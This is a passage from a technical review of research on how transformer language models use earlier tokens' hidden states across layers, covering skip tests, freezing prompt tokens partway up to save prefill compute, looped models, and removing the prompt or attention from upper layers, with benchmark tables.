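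Qwen 3 32B departs from the pattern. Its upper layers also have reduced effects on later predictions, but its lower layers make little use of one another's output at earlier tokens. Later tokens start using that output only at about layer 40 of 64, and a single layer then transfers most of it. If so, noise in the history should bring this model close to chance even at layer 30, nearly halfway up, but Csordás and colleagues didn't test this. The 8- and 14-billion-parameter Qwen 3 models behaved more like Llama, with a less pronounced divide.

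### Protein models

In *From Words to Amino Acids*, Siji, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues (2026) ran the same skip test on 26 protein language models from seven families, using 40 protein sequences. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and these models learn to predict each amino acid from the others.

Two of the families, ProGen2 and ProGen3, generate sequences from left to right, so the test needed no change. In the other five, every position can attend to positions on both sides, so there are no "later" tokens. For these, Siji and colleagues hid 15% of the amino acids, skipped a layer at a random selection of positions, and measured the effect at the hidden positions where the layer was not skipped. This tests whether a layer's computation at one position matters at another, in either direction.

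In nearly all the models, skipping lower or middle layers had large effects on other positions, while skipping many of the upper layers had little effect. The contrast generally grew with model size. In ESM2, a protein model trained to predict masked tokens, it was faint at 35 million parameters, clear at 150 million and strongest at 15 billion. The divide therefore doesn't depend on human language or on predicting text from left to right. ProGen3 also showed the divide, but it wasn't stronger in larger versions. Siji and colleagues suggest this is because ProGen3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its feed-forward weights for each token.

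ESM3 was the exception. Skipping its lowest layers had the weakest effects, and the layers that mattered most for other positions were near the middle. Its ability to predict the effects of mutations also barely improved over the first 60% of its layers. ESM3 accepts both a protein's sequence and its three-dimensional structure. Its states for the two kinds of input were very similar in those same layers, then diverged sharply. Siji and colleagues think that the lower layers mainly bring sequence and structure into a common form, which would leave the main processing for later layers. DPLM2 also accepts both inputs but doesn't show this pattern, so accepting both is not enough to produce it.

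### Harder problems and long reasoning

Hu and colleagues found about the same divide in reasoning models as in the corresponding base models, and skipping and erasure gave similar results for both. They saw no sign that reasoning models use the hidden states of earlier tokens in higher layers, as they might because long chains of reasoning involve many intermediate results. This is probably because these models reason better by writing more tokens, each of which gets a new pass through all the layers. The divide also stayed in about the same place across tasks, from everyday text completion to GSM8K and AIME problems.

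However, DeepSeek made these reasoning models by fine-tuning Qwen on text written by its larger model R1, so they may have kept the divide already present in Qwen. The result doesn't show whether a model that learns to reason through extensive reinforcement learning of its own would have the same divide. The tests also need access to hidden states, so outside researchers can run them only on models with public weights.

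Curth and colleagues object that Hu and colleagues defined difficulty loosely and averaged over many tokens, which could hide a change. Curth and colleagues' task uses short stories about families. Given that Michael has a son John and John has a sister Elizabeth, the model has to complete "Elizabeth is Michael's" with "daughter". A longer chain of relatives makes the problem harder, and the answer is always one token.

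To follow the information, the researchers changed one relation in a story, such as "brother" to "father", and kept the cases where this changed the model's answer. They then restored one token's original state at one layer and measured how much of the preference for the original answer returned. Restoring the changed word works only in layers before its information has passed to later tokens, while restoring the last token works only after the information needed for the answer has reached it. In the layers between, the information is still moving through the earlier tokens.

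In models not trained on the task, the information left the changed word at lower layers when the stories were longer. It also tended to reach the last token at lower layers, though not when the stories contained more varied relations. GPT-2 Large was an exception, as the information reached its last token at higher layers in longer stories. Overall, the models responded to harder problems mainly by starting the transfer at lower layers, and generally not by reading from higher ones. This is evidence against a completely fixed use of depth, but it doesn't contradict the finding that the upper half of the layers does little for later tokens.

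The logit lens gave a stronger sign of adaptation. In the largest Qwen models tested, and in Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-4-reasoning, answers began to emerge several layers earlier for short stories than for long ones. Only Phi-4-reasoning was trained specifically for long reasoning, so the effect doesn't require such training. Phi-4-reasoning ran without its usual prompt format, and on the longest stories its lens accuracy reached up to 50% at middle layers but only 10% at the last layer, where the top token was often a blank line to fill in. Such a late change reflects next-token prediction and has little to do with processing the story.

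### Can training move the divide?

Fine-tuning on the family stories shifted the divide considerably. Curth and colleagues trained GPT-2 and Pythia models on 1,000 stories, computing the loss only on the answer. After this training, GPT-2 Large moved information between tokens over more layers when the stories were longer, starting in a lower layer and finishing in a higher one. The range of layers was much wider when they trained all the weights than when they trained only the attention blocks. But the fully trained models lost their general language ability and did worse on stories longer than those in training.

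Csordás and colleagues' fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B changed far less than Curth and colleagues' models, even when both groups applied the error signal only to answers. Curth and colleagues used smaller models and a learning rate ten times as high, which may explain the difference. A model that must keep its other abilities can probably reorganise its layers less.

Csordás and colleagues trained small transformers, with 244 million parameters, from scratch on arithmetic. Models that learned to predict both questions and answers made little use of the question in the upper half of their layers, while those that learned to predict only the answers used it through significantly more layers. This may be because predicting the next token competes with preparing information for later tokens, as Monea and colleagues describe. When a model doesn't have to predict the question, its upper layers can use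 the question tokens to prepare information for the answer. The result is early, since Csordás and colleagues inspected only four problems by hand.

In *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?*, Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2025) changed the training procedure but kept ordinary text prediction. They compared 24-layer models with 1.7 billion parameters, all trained on 400 billion tokens. One had all 24 layers from the start. The others started with fewer, and during training the researchers repeatedly copied four layers near the middle and inserted the copies.

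In the skip test, later tokens relied more on the upper layers in the grown models than in the ordinary one. The grown models also had higher depth scores on both MATH and MQuAKE. On a small reasoning task, the ordinary model came close to its final accuracy by layer 18, whereas the grown models kept improving up to the last layer. The two grown models scored 16.1% and 18.6% on mathematical word problems, compared with 13.8% for the ordinary model. Yet all three predicted ordinary text almost equally well, with errors of 1.96 to 1.97 nats per token. So the upper layers of a 24-layer transformer don't have to matter so little for later tokens, and the model can predict text about as well when they matter more. Freezing the history halfway up would probably harm the grown models more, although Kapl and colleagues didn't test that.

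## Can earlier tokens stop being processed partway up?

Prompt tokens can usually stop being processed about two thirds of the way up a model with little effect on its answers. However, every higher layer still has to compute its own keys and values from the hidden states those tokens had when they stopped, and the last prompt token has to go through all the layers. When processing stops too early, the model first loses the ability to copy exact details from a long prompt.

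Most of the evidence comes from attempts to reduce the computation in prefill. A model normally runs every layer for every prompt token, although only the prediction after the last token is used. Stopping the other tokens at layer $k$ avoids most of the prefill computation above that layer. These attempts apply the freezing that Ben-Artzy and Schwartz tested in 2024 to larger models and standard benchmarks. Generated tokens still go through all the layers and leave up-to-date keys and values in the cache, so the frozen share of the history shrinks as the answer grows.

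### Why each layer needs its own keys and values

If a 32-layer model freezes "Italy" after layer 20, layers 21 to 32 each apply their own key and value matrices to that layer-20 state:

$$k_i^{\ell} = W_k^{\ell}\,x_i^{k}, \qquad v_i^{\ell} = W_v^{\ell}\,x_i^{k} \qquad \text{for all } \ell > k$$

These key and value projections take little compute. *SwiftKV* reports that Llama-3.1-70B uses 302 billion operations per prompt token, of which the projections take only 2.6 billion. If prompt tokens stop being processed halfway up but all of their keys and values are still computed, the total falls to 154 billion.

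Zhang and Chen (2026), in *BellowsKV*, found that reusing one layer's keys and values in the next layer fails badly, even though a token's hidden state changes little between the two. In a Llama and a Qwen model, the hidden states of adjacent layers had cosine similarities of up to 0.87 and 0.82 respectively, but the similarity between their keys was almost zero, as was the similarity between their values. Sharing one key between just two layers raised perplexity about a thousandfold, even with the best choice of key in hindsight.

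The reason is that each layer has its own projection matrices. In the earlier example, the state of "Italy" was (2, −1, 0, 2) after layer 20 and (2, 0, 1, 2) after layer 21, with a cosine similarity of 0.89. Suppose layer 21's key matrix picks out the first two coordinates and layer 22's picks out the last two. Layer 21's key is then (2, −1), which is at right angles to layer 22's key, (1, 2). If layer 22 applies its own matrix to the older state, it gets (0, 2), which has a cosine similarity of 0.89 with the correct key. Freezing the state therefore preserves much of the similarity that copying the key would lose.

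Training can remove this obstacle. *SwiftKV* includes a version of Llama-3.1-8B in which prompt tokens stop after layer 16 and all 16 higher layers share one set of keys and values. After retraining, it averaged 70.2% on seven benchmarks, compared with 72.7% when each layer had its own set. So the upper layers can largely use the same information about the prompt, though in an ordinary model each layer needs it in a different form.

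### Retraining the projections

When freezing the prompt tokens' hidden states partway up hurts performance, the cause may be the missing processing or a poor fit between the upper layers' matrices and the frozen states. Retraining those matrices helps to distinguish the two, because it can correct a poor fit but can't replace the attention and feed-forward steps that the prompt tokens skipped, except where a single matrix can produce the same result.

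*SwiftKV* retrains only the query, key and value matrices above layer $k$, which make up less than a tenth of the weights in most of these models. The altered model learns to reproduce the original model's output probabilities on about 680 million tokens of text. For Llama-3.1-8B, the retraining took three hours on eight GPUs. The table gives average scores (%) on seven tests of knowledge, common sense and school maths.

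| Model | Original | Top 25% of layers skipped | Top 50% skipped | Top 62.5% skipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 66.5 | 66.6 | 64.1 | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73.7 | 73.6 | 72.7 | 66.1 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 86.6 | – | 85.9 | – |
| Mistral-Small | 78.2 | 77.8 | 77.2 | – |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 77.4 | 76.2 | 69.9 | – |

Llama-3.1-8B lost one point when its prompt tokens stopped being processed after layer 16 of 32, and more than seven when they stopped after layer 12. Retraining did not make up for skipping the four extra layers, so the prompt tokens probably still needed some of the processing between layers 12 and 16. This fits the 2024 results, where freezing became harmless at about layer 15 on capitals and 16 on one-digit sums. Most of the loss at layer 12 came from tasks in which the model writes out its reasoning. On school maths (GSM8K), for example, it scored 82.6% originally, 79.5%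 with the freeze at layer 16 and 68.9% at layer 12.

Qwen2.5-14B already loses 7.4 points when earlier tokens stop being processed halfway through its layers. *SwiftKV* suggests this is because its hidden states change more than the other models' do between 50% and 75% of the depth. This is consistent with Hu and colleagues' measurements, which placed the divide in this model at 65% of its 48 layers, or about layer 31. Stopping at layer 24 is therefore too early, though layer 36 is late enough.

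These figures also depend on how the model was trained. When the same Llama-3.1-8B model with a freeze at layer 16 learned from the text itself instead of from the original model's probabilities, it averaged 70.1%. When all the weights in the upper half were free to change, it averaged 68.2%. A loss of one or two points could therefore come from imperfect training rather than missing computation. But none of the seven tests requires the model to find a detail in a long document, which is the most sensitive task.

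### Freezing without any training

He, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *POP*, froze prompt tokens without changing any weights. To decide which layers the prompt tokens could skip, they multiplied everything that layer $\ell$ adds to the hidden state by a number $g$, which is 1 in the normal model and 0 if the layer is missing. If $\mathcal{L}(g)$ is the error in predicting the reply, the cost of removing the layer is approximately

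$$\mathcal{L}(0) - \mathcal{L}(1) \approx -\mathcal{L}'(1) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathcal{L}''(1)$$

The model writes the replies itself. Over such replies, the average of $\mathcal{L}'$ is zero and the average of $\mathcal{L}''$ equals the average of $(\mathcal{L}')^2$, so the average of $(\mathcal{L}')^2$ is enough to rank the layers. A layer counts as important if weakening it slightly would noticeably change the probability of the model's own reply.

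He and colleagues used separate values of $g$ for prompt tokens and generated tokens. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-VL-8B, which also accepts images, the top layers had almost no importance for prompt tokens and the highest importance for generated ones. This method only measures the effect of slightly weakening one layer, so it can't show that prompt tokens can skip ten layers completely, which the benchmarks test directly.

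Llama-3.1-8B averaged 68.5% on eight benchmarks when its prompt tokens were processed only through layer 22 of 32, compared with 70.2% when they went through every layer. All eight scores fell, by 0.8 to 3.7 points. When prompt tokens skipped a third of the layers, Qwen3-VL-8B lost 0.8 points across twelve benchmarks and Gemma-3-12B lost 0.1.

Removing layers for generated tokens as well sharply lowers accuracy on GSM8K. He et al. compared their method with ShortGPT, which deletes whole layers from the model. Llama-3.1-8B originally scored 79.7% on GSM8K. It scored 77.3% with frozen prompt tokens, but only 0.4% with a quarter of its layers deleted. The model with deleted layers still scored 65.8% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, only 2.5 points below the original, so it could often recognise a correct answer but rarely write a correct solution. The two methods didn't skip exactly the same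 layers, but a gap of 77 points is too large to attribute to that alone.

He and colleagues also varied the freezing depth in Qwen3-VL-8B, which has 36 layers. The questions in HotpotQA require combining facts from several documents in the prompt.

| Top layers skipped for prompt tokens | 0% | 20% | 25% | 33% | 40% | 50% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (%) | 81.5 | 83.1 | 82.3 | 80.2 | 80.8 | 78.5 | 38.5 |
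| HotpotQA (%) | 65.5 | 65.5 | 65.8 | 63.1 | 61.7 | 34.7 | 5.5 |

With the freeze halfway up, the model loses only three points on short maths problems but almost half its score on the documents. A maths problem is a few sentences long, and the model can process its contents further while it writes the solution. For HotpotQA, it has to find the right facts among thousands of tokens and answer in a few words. Mistral-7B showed a similar contrast in 2024. Its accuracy recovered only when the freeze came at a much later layer for questions about a passage than for questions about capitals.

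The prompt tokens can do without a third of the layers only if those are the last third. When they skipped the lowest third of Qwen3-VL-8B, the model scored almost zero on both GSM8K and HotpotQA. When they skipped every third layer, it scored 56.5% on GSM8K and 6.8% on HotpotQA.

### How far the frozen keys and values drift

The frozen states become quite different from those the upper layers normally read. In the top 12 layers of Qwen3-VL-8B, He et al. found that the cosine similarity between frozen and true hidden states fell from 1 to 0.71, and the similarity between their value vectors fell as low as 0.46. Yet for generated tokens, the similarity between attention outputs stayed above 0.96 in all 12 layers.

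They attribute this to averaging, because errors in many tokens' values partly cancel when attention combines them. That is plausible if the errors point in different directions, but if every token is missing the same update, the errors would not cancel. Another possible reason is that generated tokens also attend to each other and to the last prompt token, which all go through every layer, so their keys and values are probably closer to the true ones. Heads may also put most of their weight on the first token, as they often do. Measuring the similarity separately for the part of the output that comes from the frozen tokens would show how much averaging contributes.

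These figures are hard to fit to a simple rule for how similar a replacement must be. In Deng and colleagues' experiments, noise at a cosine of 0.995 left Qwen2.5-1.5B with almost no correct answers. But Qwen3-VL-8B works almost normally with values at a cosine of 0.46, as long as the lower layers are intact and the errors come from skipped updates.

### The last prompt token

If the last prompt token, such as the "?" in the question about Italy, also stopped at layer 20, the model would have to predict the first word of its answer from a partly processed hidden state, which is the same as applying the logit lens at that layer. *SwiftKV* and He et al. therefore run this token through every layer, which adds very little computation when the prompt has thousands of tokens.

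He et al. also tried stopping the last prompt token early along with the others. Qwen3-VL-8B's score fell from 80.2% to 77.3% on GSM8K, but from 63.1% to 11.5% on HotpotQA. The difference probably comes from the form of the answers. A HotpotQA answer is often a single name, so a wrong first token usually ruins it. A GSM8K answer is a written solution, which can begin in many acceptable ways, and every token after the first still goes through all the layers.

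### Writing to memory and predicting

Ma, Li and colleagues at Nvidia (2026) ran the broadest test, in *Shallow Encoding Emits Deep Memories*, on five hybrid models with 30 to 320 billion parameters. In these models, most of the layers that combine information across tokens keep a fixed-size recurrent state, and the rest use ordinary attention. When a token is frozen at layer $k$, each attention layer above $k$ computes the token's keys and values from its layer-$k$ hidden state, and each recurrent layer above $k$ uses that same hidden state to update its recurrent state. Errors may be more harmful in a recurrent layer, because it mixes each token's contribution into a state that all later tokens read.

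Ma and colleagues measured the effect on web text, using prompts of about 3,500 tokens and the next 256 tokens as the continuation. Without any training, freezing the prompt at 63% to 89% of the depth changed the models' predictions by a KL divergence of 0.03 to 0.09 nats per token. When they instead sent the state at the same layer straight to the output, as the logit lens does, the divergence was 6.8 to 11.1 nats.

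Ma and colleagues attribute this contrast to the two uses of a layer. At "Italy", the output of layer 40 of the 48 in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next can influence the answer only by changing what the layers above it write to memory. At "?", the layer's output also helps form the prediction. They conclude that writing a useful memory of a token takes much less computation than predicting the next one.

Ma and colleagues chose each model's freezing depth partly by requiring that the prediction error rise by no more than 0.075 nats per token. This guaranteed a small rise, so the depth at which each model met the limit is more informative. Four models met it at 60% to 70% of their layers, but Nemotron-3.5-Super met it only at 89%. GLM-5.3-Flash met it at 60%, but a separate requirement on copying moved its freeze up to 69%. The error increases steadily as the freeze moves to lower layers. For the 52-layer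 Nemotron-3.5-Lightning, the rise was 0.075 nats with the freeze at layer 33, 0.127 at layer 26 and 0.182 at layer 19. Even the largest of these rises increases perplexity by only about 20%.

The figures for reading out a prediction are too high to show how much information the states contain. Giving equal probability to every token in a vocabulary of 150,000 would produce a divergence of at most 11.9 nats, so the readout was in some cases little better than ignoring the text. The logit lens can miss information in a state, and a trained readout would probably narrow the gap considerably.

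### One layer at a time

A fairer comparison skips the same layer in both conditions. In one condition, Ma and colleagues skipped a layer's output for the prompt tokens only, while the layer still wrote its keys and values or updated its recurrent state. In the other, they ran the prompt normally and skipped the layer only for the continuation tokens.

Skipping a layer for the prompt did less damage than skipping it for the continuation in all 16 sampled layers of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, in 16 of 17 in Nemotron-3.5-Lightning, in 18 of 22 in Nemotron-3.5-Super, and in 23 of the 26 layers below the last in Kimi-Linear. In layers above the freezing depth, skipping for the continuation did 5 to 96 times as much damage across the five models, although it altered far fewer tokens. In the lower half of GLM-5.3-Flash, however, skipping a layer for the prompt did more damage.

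The hybrids provide limited evidence about attention, because only five layers above the freeze use it in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next and only one does in Nemotron-3.5-Super. Ma and colleagues also chose the depth so that the first layer above the freeze is always an attention layer, which reads the same state it would read without the freeze. In Nemotron-3.5-Super, freezing without training therefore leaves all the prompt's keys and values correct and changes only recurrent states.

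This makes Ma and colleagues' test on an ordinary transformer, Qwen3-8B-Base, especially useful. Skipping a layer for the prompt was less harmful in 34 of the 35 layers below the last, and the architecture guarantees that skipping the last layer for the prompt does no harm. This agrees with Csordás and colleagues, who found that skipping a layer in the upper half for earlier tokens had little effect on later ones. But Csordás and colleagues reported the largest effect on any token, while Ma and colleagues averaged over all tokens, and an average can hide a failure that affects only a few.

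### What the average hides

Ma and colleagues therefore added a copying test. They hid a sentence giving a record's identifier, a random 36-character string, in 4,000 to 16,000 tokens of web text. The model had to reproduce the identifier exactly. The table compares results on this test with the rise in prediction error on ordinary text, both measured without training.

| Model | Prompt stops after layer | Rise in error (nats per token) | Identifiers copied with the freeze | Identifiers copied normally |
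|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 31 of 48 | 0.074 | 290 | 297 |
| Nemotron-3.5-Lightning | 33 of 52 | 0.075 | 1,498 | 1,500 |
| Kimi-Linear | 19 of 27 | 0.031 | 1,500 | 1,497 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 27 of 45 | 0.045 | 269 | 595 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 31 of 45 | 0.035 | 530 | 595 |
| Nemotron-3.5-Super | 78 of 88 | 0.065 | 1,494 | 1,496 |

With the freeze at layer 27, GLM-5.3-Flash failed to copy more than half of the identifiers it normally could. Yet its average error rose less than that of three models that copied almost perfectly. Moving the freeze up four layers reduced its average error by only 0.01 nats but almost doubled the number of correct copies.

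One reason is that every token of an identifier has to be right. If each of $n$ tokens goes wrong independently with probability $\eta$, the chance of at least one mistake is

$$1 - (1-\eta)^n$$

With an error rate of 3% per token, 53% of the copies of a 25-token identifier will contain at least one error. Ordinary web text also contains few tokens that a model can predict only by copying a random string. If one token in 200 is like this and the freeze raises the loss on each by 2 nats, the average loss rises by only 0.01 nats.

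The same thing happened when Ma and colleagues compressed the frozen states of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next to save storage. One compressed version kept 85% of the variance in what the layers had added to the token embeddings and raised the average error by only 0.01 nats. But with it, the model could no longer copy 227 of the 290 identifiers it could copy from the uncompressed states. Information about a token's exact identity apparently lies in directions that account for little of the hidden state's variance.

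Four smaller models, including Qwen3-8B-Base, gave similar results. When earlier tokens were frozen 50% to 75% of the way up the layers, without extra training, the models' average score on maths, common-sense and science questions stayed within 2% of the original. The main loss was in finding a specific detail in prompts of 2,000 to 8,000 tokens. This helps explain why Qwen3-VL-8B lost so much more on HotpotQA than on GSM8K when its prompt tokens stopped being processed halfway up.

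### Missing processing or a poor fit?

Freezing could harm copying because the frozen states lack the necessary detail or because the upper layers' matrices can't extract it. Retraining suggests that the matrices are the main problem. Ma and colleagues trained copies of the components that write each upper layer's memory and left the original model unchanged. After training on a billion tokens, Qwen3-8B-Base recovered the details it had lost with the freeze at layer 22 of 36. In GLM-5.3-Flash, a preliminary trained version with the freeze at layer 27 copied 528 identifiers instead of 269. The prompt tokens still skipped the same layers, so most of the missing identifiers must have been recoverable from the layer-27 states.

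The trained components achieved this without closely reproducing the original memories. Above the first frozen layer, their keys and values differed from the originals by 2% to 79%, measured as squared error relative to the originals' size. The recurrent states differed by 20% to 52% on average. Yet the KL divergence of the models' predictions was only 0.004 to 0.032 nats per token. Ma and colleagues trained mainly for correct predictions. The result suggests that the upper layers can use quite different memories of the prompt as long as those memories preserve what the predictions depend on.

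They then compared the trained versions of six checkpoints from the five models with the originals on eleven benchmarks, including retrieval from prompts of up to 128,000 tokens. In 63 of the 66 comparisons, the frozen version scored higher than the original or within two standard errors of it. The frozen versions also stored the recurrent states in compressed form, which may have lowered their scores slightly, so freezing alone may do slightly less harm.

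Copying is still not quite perfect. On two tasks of finding identifiers in 128,000 tokens, the original Qwen3.8-Flash-Next made no mistakes in 100 attempts at each. The frozen version made one mistake on one task and five on the other, where the prompt contained many similar identifiers. The frozen version also read its frozen states in a compressed form, which may account for some of the errors.

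### Looped models

Looped transformers, which apply the same few layers over and over, offer another way to test this. A state from loop 16 passes through the same key and value matrices as one from loop 32, so a poor fit between states and matrices should be less of a problem. *Not All Loops Cost the Same* (Du, Cheng et al., 2026) gave prompt tokens fewer loops than generated tokens, without further training. With 16 loops for prompt tokens and 32 for generated tokens, the looped model Huginn lost 0.09 points on HotpotQA and handled 1.87 times as many requests per second.

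The last prompt token again needed full depth. With the rest of the prompt already at 16 loops, Du and colleagues cut this token from 32 loops to 16, and the score fell by 1.74 points. Running every token for 16 loops, including the generated ones, lowered the score by about the same amount. For these short answers, nearly all the harm from fewer loops therefore seems to come from the first predicted word.

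The safe depth also depended on the task. With 14 loops for generated tokens, cutting the prompt from 14 loops to 8 raised Huginn's accuracy on GSM8K by 0.7 points but lowered it by 4.4 on ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions. The amount the prompt's states would have changed in the skipped loops was a poor predictor of the loss in accuracy. On GSM8K, most of Huginn's prompt states after 8 loops differed from their 14-loop versions by up to 61% of the state's size, yet accuracy did not fall. In another looped model, based on OLMo, most states after 8 loops were within 4% of their 32-loop versions, but accuracy fell by 1.3 points. A change of about one point on GSM8K could be chance, but the drop on ARC is large enough to suggest that some tasks need the later processing of the prompt.

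## Can the upper layers do without earlier tokens altogether?

A model that hasn't been trained to work without the prompt can usually do so only in its top few layers, unless it needs the prompt just to identify the task. After fine-tuning, Llama-3.1-8B performs almost as well when the top eight of its 32 layers have no access to the prompt.

Removing the prompt tokens' states from the upper layers restricts the model more than freezing them, because any information the upper layers need from the prompt must already be in the current token's state or in the states of previously generated tokens.

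Removing the prompt from the upper layers also saves more memory than freezing it, because those layers no longer need a key and a value for every prompt token. With a 128,000-token prompt, Oh and colleagues measured a cache of 12 GiB instead of 16 GiB when the top quarter of layers had no access to the prompt, and generation was 1.22 times as fast. When they froze the prompt at the same layer with the *POP* method, the cache stayed at 16 GiB and generation was no faster.

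### Training a model to do without the prompt

Oh and colleagues call their method SPEED. They fine-tuned the base version of Llama-3.1-8B on 178,502 examples of instructions and replies, once with normal attention and once for each of several cutoffs $K$. Prompt tokens pass through only the first $K$ layers. Generated tokens pass through all 32, but above layer $K$ they can attend only to a small set of tokens $V$:

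$$a_n^{\ell} = \sum_{i\in V}\alpha_{n,i}^{\ell}\,v_i^{\ell}, \qquad V = \{\text{first token}\}\cup\{\text{generated tokens up to } n\}, \qquad \ell > K$$

The table gives average scores by type of task for the version in which the first token stays visible.

| Layers with access to the prompt | All tasks | Knowledge | Reasoning | Code | Maths | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–32 | 51.4 | 44.9 | 57.8 | 74.6 | 46.6 | 36.1 |
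| 1–28 | 51.3 | 45.7 | 57.0 | 75.2 | 46.6 | 34.9 |
| 1–24 | 51.2 | 46.0 | 58.0 | 75.4 | 45.3 | 33.9 |
| 1–20 | 49.9 | 45.1 | 56.1 | 75.5 | 42.9 | 32.3 |
| 1–16 | 45.4 | 43.0 | 44.0 | 71.0 | 40.6 | 29.9 |

Code is the most robust type of task, with the model writing programs as well as before even when its top 12 layers have no access to the problem description. The code scores come from only 164 problems, so differences of a few points could be chance. In the model with full access, attention to the prompt is most selective at layer 3 for code and at layers 13 to 15 for the other types of task. This fits the scores, although attention weights alone don't show which layers the answer depends on.

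Maths and instruction following get worse sooner. With the cutoff at layer 20, the score fell by 5% on GSM8K, from 67.2 to 64.1, and by 16% on the harder MATH dataset, from 25.9 to 21.7. On IFEval, which checks whether a reply obeys explicit requirements, the score was 63.2 with full access and 62.5, 60.6, 56.9 and 52.7 from the highest cutoff to the lowest. With 541 prompts, a two-point gap could easily be chance, but the score fell at every step, so the decline is probably real.

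The reasoning score hardly changes down to layer 20 and then drops by 12 points. The largest drop is on DROP, a reading comprehension test that often requires counting or arithmetic, where the score falls from 50.7 to 35.9.

Hiding the first token as well makes the model unstable. With the cutoff at layer 24, 10.3% of its answers on PopQA, a set of factual questions, ended in a repeating loop, compared with none when the first token was visible, and its score fell from 27.2 to 18.3. The loops can't fully explain the low score, because with the cutoff at layer 20 they almost disappeared but the score was still only 20.0. Oh and colleagues point out that the upper layers have very few tokens to attend to at the start of a reply.

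The prompt's content can still reach the upper layers indirectly. A generated token such as "Rome" attends to the whole prompt in the lower layers, and later tokens can attend to that token's state in the upper ones. The variant that also blocks attention to other generated tokens prevents this. It lowered the average from 51.3 to 50.0 with the cutoff at layer 28, and by four points with the cutoff at layer 24. So after fine-tuning, the top four layers can do without nearly all of the history with only a small drop in the average, but the top eight still make substantial use of earlier generated tokens.

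### The same restriction without the training

These scores come from models trained for the restriction. Oh and colleagues also tested a model without that training. They fine-tuned it with full access and hid the prompt from its upper layers only at test time. The table compares it with the models trained for the restriction on three sets of questions about documents, finding a planted item in texts of up to about 130,000 tokens, and summarizing news. The first four columns give the percentage of exact matches. The last gives BERTScore, which measures how close a summary is in meaning to a reference summary.

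| Access to the prompt | HotpotQA | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | Planted item | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All layers | 55.4 | 78.3 | 47.6 | 93.3 | 24.7 |
| Layers 1–28, untrained | 55.3 | 77.5 | 48.1 | 93.2 | 20.8 |
| Layers 1–24, untrained | 37.5 | 66.9 | 35.3 | 80.6 | 14.5 |
| Layers 1–24, trained | 55.4 | 78.9 | 46.3 | 94.7 | 24.6 |
| Layers 1–20, trained | 51.0 | 71.9 | 42.9 | 96.8 | 23.1 |
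| Layers 1–16, trained | 29.1 | 37.6 | 22.1 | 44.2 | 22.4 |

Without training, the model answers questions normally when the prompt is removed from its top four layers, but it loses 18 points on HotpotQA when the prompt is removed from its top eight. Qwen3-VL-8B, also without training, kept its full HotpotQA score when its prompt tokens were frozen rather than removed in the top quarter of its layers. The comparison is rough because the models differ, but it suggests that frozen prompt tokens still supply much of the information these layers use from the prompt.

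Part of the 18-point loss may come from the attention sink. The trained models in the table could attend to the first token in every layer, but the untrained ones apparently could not. Nobody has reported testing the untrained models with the first token visible, so we can't tell how much of the recovery is due to the training.

Summaries were worse even when only the top four layers couldn't access the prompt. Similarly, skipping attention in the upper layers harmed summaries in all three models that Ben-Artzy and Schwartz tested. But a model trained to use the prompt in only 16 layers had a BERTScore of 22.4, higher than the model without this training had when it used the prompt in 28 layers. Without the training, the upper layers probably failed because their input was unfamiliar, not because summarizing requires access to the article in those layers. However, BERTScore might miss wrong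 details.

Training can also improve the 16-layer version's poor results on documents. Oh and colleagues started from the ready-made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and trained a small set of added weights on HotpotQA examples. With the prompt visible in only 16 layers, this model scored 55.0 on HotpotQA and 88.8 on finding the planted item, compared with 60.8 and 97.7 for the same training with full access.

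### Recognising a task and carrying it out

A prompt can both specify a task and supply the material for it. Sia, Mueller and Duh (2024) separated these two uses in translation between English and French. They tested GPT-Neo-2.7B, BLOOM-3B, Llama-7B and the chat version of Llama-7B, all small, older models not fine-tuned for the restriction.

The prompt had up to three parts: an instruction such as "Translate from English to French", five translated examples and a new sentence to translate. The researchers labelled the sentences with a neutral "Q:" and "A:" to avoid revealing the task. They masked either the examples alone or both the examples and the instruction from a chosen layer upward, but left the new sentence visible. They scored the translations with BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with a reference.

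When the mask began in the lowest layers, the models hardly translated. As its starting layer moved up through the middle layers, scores rose steeply, by more than 20 BLEU points in some cases, and then levelled off. GPT-Neo no longer needed the examples from about layer 25 of 32, BLOOM from about layer 15 to 20 of 30, and the Llama models from about layer 13 to 15 of 32. A closer comparison of the two Llama models put this point at about layer 14 for translation into English and 18 for translation into French. The chat version levelled off at the same layer as the base model.

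The same models needed access to the source sentence through many more layers. When Sia and colleagues masked the whole prompt and left only the generated text visible, GPT-Neo and Llama never reached their normal scores, whichever layer the mask began at. So a model can identify the task as translation into French by mid-depth, yet still need access to the English sentence near the top. But masking the whole prompt probably also hides the first token, which may account for part of the difference.

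Sia and colleagues also skipped attention in one layer at a time. Llama-7B's translation into French suffered most when the skipped layer was around layers 15 to 18, close to where the examples stopped mattering. In GPT-Neo, skipping attention in almost any single layer above about layer 15 did little harm. But GPT-Neo still benefited from the examples up to layer 25, so this single-layer test understates how much it depends on them.

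### Removing attention from selected layers

Some researchers remove attention permanently from the layers that seem to need it least. He, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *What Matters in Transformers?*, ranked attention blocks by how little they change the hidden state $x$ to which they add their output $a$:

$$S = 1 - \cos(x,\; x + a)$$

If an attention block adds a vector a tenth as long as the hidden state and at right angles to it, the cosine is 0.995 and the score is only 0.005. They computed the scores once on ordinary text, removed the lowest-ranked blocks and tested the models on eight benchmarks without retraining. The table gives the average accuracy.

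| Blocks removed | Llama-2-13B (40 layers) | Mistral-7B (32 layers) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.2 | 70.3 |
| 8 attention | 68.1 | 69.8 |
| 12 attention | – | 67.3 |
| 16 attention | 66.1 | – |
| 20 attention | 64.9 | – |
| 8 feed-forward | 61.9 | 53.4 |

Removing eight feed-forward blocks does a lot of harm, but removing eight attention blocks does almost none. Removing half of Llama-2-13B's attention blocks lowers its average benchmark score by 3.3 points. This loss is larger than it looks, because every benchmark offers a fixed set of answers and guessing would average about 37.5%. The full model scores 30.7 points above guessing, so it loses about a tenth of that lead.

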